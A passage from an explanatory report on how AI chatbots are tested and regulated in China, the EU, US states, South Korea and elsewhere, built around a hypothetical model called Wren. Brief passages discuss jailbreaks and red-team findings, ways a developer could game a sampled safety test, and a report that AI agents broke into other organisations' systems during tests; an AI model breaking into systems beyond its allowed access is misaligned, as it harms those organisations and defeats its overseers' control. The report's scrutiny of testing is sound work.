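Suppose Siskin gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, so Siskin's true rate on a very large bank is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about 1.3 points because the sample covers half of it.

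A chatbot slightly below the standard can pass by luck. If 89% of Siskin's answers on a very large question bank were acceptable, it would have about a 17% chance of reaching 900 acceptable answers in the test. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, so a company that drew five fresh samples would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.83^5), and could report that result.

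The choice of questions is a bigger problem than sampling error, because the company writes the question bank and a larger sample cannot correct for easy questions. The test also does not require jailbreak attempts. The company has to monitor for malicious inputs, but the standard sets no pass mark for resisting them.

A model can score well on average and still fail every question on one type of risk. In a bank of 2,000 questions, each of the 14 smaller types may have only 20, or 1% of the total. Siskin could answer every question in nine of these types badly and still score 91% if its other answers were perfect. The 14 types include danger to a person's physical or mental health.

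The bank consists of questions about risks, and most users ask about other things, so a score of 90% does not mean that one in ten of Siskin's everyday answers is illegal or harmful. The test also measures the model's output before any filtering, so the public may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests. A pass is reasonable evidence that the model handles most of the questions its maker thought of, but poor evidence about rare failures or failures that a user deliberately tries to cause.

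### Political control and severe risks

Some of these tests check for harms that regulators elsewhere also worry about, such as discrimination and leaks of personal information. Others protect the Chinese state by failing answers that incite subversion or separatism, or that harm the "national image". False information is a separate category, so a chatbot could apparently fail for an accurate answer that embarrassed the government.

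The bank must include at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on "socialist core values". The second group covers terrorism and pornography as well as politics, so political questions need not make up most of the bank. A single pass mark combines all these subjects, so a score of 93% does not show whether the other 7% of answers insulted women, revealed someone's address or criticised the government.

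The standard barely addresses the severe risks that Anthropic and OpenAI test for. None of the 31 types names malware, cyberattacks, or biological or chemical weapons. A company could include questions about them under terrorism, national security or the catch-all for content that the law prohibits, but it does not have to. Even then, the test would show whether Siskin gave a bad answer but would not measure how much it could help an attacker who got past its refusals.

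TC260-003 went a little further, telling companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on its possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the national standard omits the passage. Other rules may cover some of the dangers. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes separate measures on AI ethics and AI agents from July 2026.

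### Companion chatbots

The 2026 rules on human-like AI address a harm that the 1,000-question test would probably miss. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the CAC and four other bodies issued the rules on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Customer service and office tools that don't do this are exempt.

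A company must assess a service with human-like features when it launches the service or when it adds such features to an existing product. According to Mondaq, this assessment is separate from those for the service and algorithm filings. It covers, among other things, how the company handles users in crisis and protects minors. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Services also need an assessment if they undergo a major change caused by new technology or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Companies that reach either size send the report to their provincial cyberspace office, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (Zhang and Cai, 2026). The later checks make sense because emotional dependence develops over weeks or months. At launch, an assessor can examine the design but can't yet measure users' dependence.

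The rules affected products before taking effect. Mondaq reports that the operators of several leading AI apps announced plans to close their agent services on 15 July, and some moved the services to dedicated apps. Only one of the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October was a human-like service.

### Whether filing works as a licence

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year, so the system is growing quickly. These figures do not count models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

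The Interim Measures do not call a filing a permit, and they mention permits in a separate article, for services that need one under other laws. They set no criteria for refusing a filing and no deadline for a decision.

In practice, filing seems to work much like a licence for the services it covers. In 2025, the CAC ran a national campaign against AI misuse that included action against unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products, unauthorised copies of people's faces and voices, and related advertising. By June 2025, platforms there had removed more than 820,000 items and more than 2,700 AI agents. These totals combine several kinds of violation, so they do not show how many services lacked a filing.

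Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. TC260-003 also called for companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that is on file, which gives foundation model developers another reason to file. Foreign companies also file. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report from 9 November that Apple had completed filing for Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops.

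The system seems weaker after launch. The national standard requires a company to reassess its model after an important update, but the company can do this internally. In September and October, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. Companies surely updated far more models than that, so most updates probably relied on the company's own judgement.

### Reasons for the system and criticism of it

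The Interim Measures give equal weight to development and security and provide for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Chinese scholars give more specific reasons for regulating human-like AI services. Lin Wei, president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in Global Times' *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services* that emotional AI creates subtle risks and that clear responsibilities will help the industry develop safely. His colleague Chen Liang expects the rules to discourage companies from making their products as absorbing as possible (Guo 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

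That is a good argument in the case of companion chatbots, because a company can profit from a lonely user's dependence and the user may not recognise it. But it does not justify penalising answers that harm the national image, where the government is protecting itself from criticism. ABC Color describes the content rules as part of Beijing's system of information control, and CSET describes the guidance on political questions as specific to China's tightly censored internet.

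CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The 2025 campaign only partly resolves this doubt, because checking whether someone read 4,000 items of training data takes officials much more work than checking whether an app displays a filing number.

AI companies also have considerable influence over how their products are tested. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped to draft the national standard. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but a company that helped to set the pass mark can also write the test questions and grade its own chatbot's answers. A 90% score would be far more convincing if an independent assessor had tested the chatbot with secret questions.

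## Reviewing one release under several jurisdictions

Chinese officials examine how a chatbot answers risky questions, while an Illinois auditor will check whether its developer followed its own safety framework. A developer that launches in both places has to satisfy both reviewers, and evidence that convinces one may be of little use to the other.

Suppose the makers of Wren, the invented chatbot, plan to release it on 17 January 2028 in the European Union, California, New York, Illinois, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China. They trained the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had revenue of $900 million in 2027. They have signed the EU's Code of Practice and offer Wren as a general assistant, not for hiring or any other use on the EU's high-risk list. The table assumes that the laws of December 2026 stay as they are.

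| Place | What triggers the rules | Due before launch | Who reviews | What the public sees | What can stop the launch | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, red-teaming, model report | External evaluators under the Code; the AI Office receives the report | Summaries of the training data and safety framework | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first | Yes |
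| California | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report | Nobody outside the company | Both documents, with redactions | No reviewer; the state can seek penalties | Yes |
| New York | As in California | Safety framework, transparency report, registration | Nobody outside the company | Both documents, with redactions | No reviewer; the state can seek penalties | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
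| Illinois | As in California | Disclosure statement, safety framework, transparency report | An auditor, once a year | Framework and report, later an audit summary | A missing disclosure statement | No: filing starts in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
| UK | No frontier AI law | Nothing specific to frontier models | AISI, if the developer agrees | Whatever AISI or the developer publishes | Only the developer's own decision | No such law |
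| South Korea | Generative AI; more than 10^26 FLOP and other criteria for the safety duties | User notices and labels, risk management, local representative | The science ministry can investigate | Notices and labels | The ministry can order a company to suspend or correct a service | Yes, with most fines deferred |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment, algorithm and service filings | The company or a third party, then cyberspace officials | Filing number | An incomplete filing | Yes |

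Illinois and China both require a completed filing, but only China's depends on test results. Of the seven, only the EU requires outside testing before launch, through its Code, which Wren's makers chose to sign. The Illinois audit duty begins 16 days before the launch, too late for an auditor to finish a report by then.

The table leaves out the US Commerce Department's power to require an export licence, which removed Claude Fable 5 from the market in 2026. If Wren's makers are American, the department could require one for Wren, which would disrupt all seven launches at once.

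### The EU's compute threshold and the American one

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. A large training run can pass the second threshold within weeks of the first. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the model passes the EU threshold after about six days and the states' threshold after about 58. Training Wren at this rate would take about 116 days. If the developer stopped after 30 days, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's rules for the most capable models would apply but the states' would not.

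Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the same threshold for some of its requirements. President Trump's June 2026 order sets no compute threshold.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early which rules to prepare for. It cannot know a model's hacking skill that early. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods produce the same skill with less compute. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission add models below its compute threshold, whereas the state definitions depend on the threshold.

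The American revenue condition creates another gap, because the EU's rules would still cover a laboratory whose sales were too low for the states' strictest duties. The condition also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company close to the $500 million threshold might launch in January before its accountants know whether it exceeded it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), groups the law's requirements into transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

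In South Korea, users must be told in advance that they are dealing with AI, because Wren is generative AI. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a notice or logo on the screen may be enough for answers that stay inside the chatbot. Realistic images or videos that users can download need a clearer label.

The safety duties are to identify, assess and reduce risks. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), citing a notice about the law's enforcement decree, describes a single test of at least 10^26 FLOP. The exporters' guide adds two more criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. If a model must meet all three, the Korean rule is narrower than the American one, even though the FLOP threshold is the same. Wren would probably meet all three.

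The high-impact rules could also apply if a hospital used Wren to help diagnose patients. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of duties. Operators of high-impact AI need human oversight, a plan to protect users, and records of their safety measures. They must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build the AI into a product, which is weaker than a duty to complete the assessment.

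Foreign companies without a Korean office may need a local representative. Wren's makers would need one because their total revenue exceeds one trillion won, about $662 million. A smaller developer could also need one if it had $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

The fines are small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists fines of up to 30 million won for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A press report on Slashdot, *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, puts the maximum at $20,300 and describes a milder procedure, in which the government fines only companies that ignore a corrective order. Wren's makers earn that much in about 12 minutes, so the power to suspend the service would worry them far more.

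Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the South Korean government would also hold off on investigations and sanctions for at least a year, and that it might extend this period. The exporters' guide mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Nobody can yet tell whether any leniency will remain in January 2028.

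The rules may change by then. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security.

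### From seven lists of duties to one set of records

Wren's makers could start with a single inventory of every version that anyone can use: the website, the phone app, the programming interface and the internal version with fewer filters. For each version, they would record the checkpoint, the training FLOP, the safeguards, the countries where it is available and a responsible employee. Sharing these records across all seven jurisdictions would avoid having a separate team for each one ask the same engineers for the same logs. The makers could also use the records to notice when extra reinforcement learning had pushed a model over a threshold.

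They then match each legal duty to a control, meaning a routine that someone carries out, and to the evidence that the routine produces.

| Duty | Control | Shared evidence | Local addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Test and red-team the release checkpoint | Logs, transcripts, red-team report | External evaluators for the EU |
| Report serious incidents | Staff on call decide within 24 hours whether to report | Timed incident log | Each authority's form and deadline |
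| Tell users about AI | Show a notice before the first message | Dated screenshots | Korean notice, Chinese filing number |
| Keep promises in the safety framework | Check each promise before release | Signed checklist and exceptions | Annual auditor for Illinois |

The second row follows Mondaq's advice to plan for the shortest deadline among the three states, which is Illinois's deadline for the most urgent incidents.

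The evidence goes into one file, where each item carries a date, an author and the identifier of the checkpoint it concerns. Keeping several copies of a document is risky because a correction can miss one of them. Access should still differ by item, since a lawyer writing the Korean notice doesn't need a working jailbreak.

Before launch, an employee responsible for each jurisdiction signs to confirm that the local work is complete. The signature is only useful if she can refuse to sign without losing her job, and if the release system keeps Wren unavailable there until she signs. After launch, the file must be reopened, and the affected items returned to their owners, if there is a new checkpoint, a weaker filter, a new tool such as web browsing, a serious incident or a change in the law.

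### One red-team report in seven places

Suppose an outside firm spends 20 business days attacking Wren. The firm has access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with few safeguards. Its report covers hacking and biological weapons and describes 14 successful attacks, 11 of which the company has fixed.

In the EU, the company can use the report as evidence of external evaluation for those two risks. The Code also covers harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model, so the company still needs evidence on those. In California, New York and Illinois, it can summarise the results in its transparency report, explain how far outsiders took part, and leave out instructions that would help an attacker. In Korea, the report supports the risk assessment. In Britain, AISI could use it to avoid repeating attacks and spend its limited time on new ones.

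The report helps least in China. An official there can learn almost nothing from its fourteen jailbreaks about how Wren scores on 1,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, or about the quality of its training data. Wren's makers need a new test in Chinese, and some of them may not want to send a foreign government a list of working attacks.

Language can limit the report elsewhere too. If the firm worked only in English, it would have missed the Welsh jailbreak described at the start of this account, and perhaps a Korean one. The report also can't satisfy the Illinois auditor. It may prove that the company tested Wren, but she has to find out whether the company kept its other promises, including in the months before the red-teamers arrived.

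The report also becomes outdated if the company retrains the model to block the last three attacks, because the firm tested an earlier checkpoint. The company could have the firm repeat the 14 attacks in a day or two. That would show whether the fixes work, but not whether retraining introduced a new weakness.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an attempt at a single compliance document for several jurisdictions. Mondaq describes it as expressly designed for California, New York and Illinois, but OpenAI's announcement names only California's law and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework also names only these two, though it refers to "various frontier AI laws". The three states impose similar duties, so the document may still cover much of what New York and Illinois require. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal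 framework* describes the three state laws as a developing "harmonized" approach.

The framework combines the legal terms where possible, using "systemic" risk to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The same risk assessment produces what the EU calls a model report and California calls a transparency report. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly because its definitions of severe risk differ from the legal ones and do not depend on compute thresholds.

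OpenAI divides responsibility for compliance by jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU's Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so a regulator in Brussels has a European company to question.

OpenAI also says it will update the model report for a model subject to EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It does not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for a coming release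 saves paperwork, but the old model may stay on sale long after the new one arrives.

The framework has a less strict passage on external experts, under which OpenAI "may" seek their input, including from independent evaluators. The Code that OpenAI signed generally requires external evaluation, so readers need both documents to learn what the company must do. A single framework that covers several laws can describe the duties they share more clearly than those that only one law imposes.

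### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform its framework. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. An organisation following the standard must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, compare them with the 38 in the standard's annex, and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

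A certification body first reads the documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It covers only a stated scope, so a company could have the office that sells Wren certified but leave out the office that trains it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, adding to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The audit team needs to understand AI technology and its risks as well as auditing, and the certifier must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's work. Under the general standard, a certifier may not consult on a management system that it certifies. New York City sets no comparable qualifications for the people who audit hiring software.

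The certifier checks the company's procedure rather than attacking the model herself. Suppose Wren's makers require a red-team exercise before each release, a manager's review of the results and a written decision. The certifier samples three releases and finds the records for all of them. She can confirm that the company followed its procedure, even if the red-teamers were inexperienced or the manager accepted a safeguard that failed 40% of the time. Two companies could use identical procedures, and one could still release a much more dangerous model than the other.

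Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This does not show that the certifier made a mistake, because the certificate covers the company's management system and does not predict how a particular agent will behave. A management system should help a company investigate such an incident and change its routines.

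The certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act, for which European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard.

### Published mappings and Singapore's AI Verify

Several organisations publish crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one standard to those of another. NIST, the US standards agency, offers one between its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published another between the NIST framework and AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework.

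A crosswalk can save Wren's makers days of reading by showing that a record they keep for one standard may also be useful for another. But it matches requirements by subject, without comparing how strict they are. One standard may leave a company to choose suitable tests, while China's sets a sample size and a pass mark. A crosswalk could list both under testing, even though a company could meet the first and fail the second.

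AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's processes with software that tests models. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight. Companies use it voluntarily, and it has no pass mark that certifies a system as safe. Singapore later added Project Moonshot, a set of tools for testing and red-teaming language models.

In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The participants tested real applications, not models in isolation, and their experience suggests why one report is hard to reuse. They had trouble deciding what to test because the risks depended on how each organisation used its application. They rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testing only the final answer could miss where an application went wrong, so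 some testers also examined the intermediate steps. Many used another language model to grade answers, but people had to check its grades.

The pilot was small and its participants volunteered, so it cannot show how well a compulsory scheme would work. It still gives Wren's makers a reason to test the Korean and European products in the form users will receive, even if both run on the same model.

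### One strict standard, regional versions or a late launch

Wren's makers could follow the strictest applicable rule in every jurisdiction. This works well for deadlines and severe risks. If they test every model above 10^25 FLOP as the EU requires, they need no new programme when a model passes 10^26. The approach fails where rules conflict. China's standard penalises answers that harm the "national image", and a single global version designed to meet that standard would give users in California the same guarded answers about Chinese politics.

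Regional versions avoid that problem. Apple took this route in China, where Alibaba's chairman said in 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones. But each version needs its own review, because a different classifier or system prompt can undo a safeguard that testers found sound in another country. If outside reviewers needed 20 business days for each of seven versions, they would need 140 in total.

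A company can also delay its launch in jurisdictions where the rules are harder to meet. In June 2023, Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. Google launched there a month later with more privacy controls. The regulator had obtained a delay and some changes even though it had no power to license chatbots. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features in the EU, citing competition rules, and didn't release them on iPhones there until spring 2025. Such a delay may be as much a negotiating tactic as a safety measure.

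Delaying Wren's launch in one region protects people there from privacy violations and misleading advice. It does little to protect them from the severe risks, because an attacker in Ohio can use Wren to break into a hospital's network in Lyon even if Wren is unavailable in France. Wren's makers would do best to apply one strict standard to severe risks everywhere and limit regional versions to differences in language, notices and local content rules. They also need a reliable way to switch Wren off in one region, so that a local order does not force them to withdraw it everywhere.

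### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments have begun to develop tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dates from 2024. AISI lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. Cooperation helps here because an institute in Nairobi can judge whether a refusal in Swahili makes sense, which few testers in London could do.

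The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to approve a product. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network's members plan to hold joint exercises and share domestic results "as appropriate". That wording allows each government to withhold sensitive findings.

### The calls for independent evaluation

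Twenty-two political leaders issued a joint statement on 21 September 2026, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

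The statement is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the word appears in a request to companies, not in a commitment by the signatories to pass laws. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and creates no testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Jefferson Public Radio reports that, according to Finland's foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries supported the statement by October.

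France did sign a second declaration on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols and test results.

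If every report gave the checkpoint, the safeguards, the evaluator's access and the number of attempts in a standard format, a reviewer in Seoul could quickly see what she still needed to test. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

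### Whether one country accepts another's audit

None of the rules in the table allows another country's AI audit to replace its own review. There is little to accept so far, because Illinois is the only one of the seven places that will require annual audits of frontier developers, and it has no audit reports yet. The closest arrangement is within the United States, where Illinois can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules.

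Under the EU's AI Act, an assessor from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body if it meets equivalent requirements. That would help the maker of a face recognition system, but it would not help Wren's makers because they don't need a notified body.

ISO certificates are more easily accepted abroad because the national bodies that accredit certifiers recognise one another's work. Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States go further and can all use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, although each still decides whether to allow the device to be sold. A similar arrangement for AI could let one auditor examine a developer's record-keeping, security and release decisions for several governments, while each government tested the model for the harms it cared about.

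Agreement on even that much depends on the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. In the same report, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to win over the largest companies. These governments would have more to offer the companies if one good audit could replace several.
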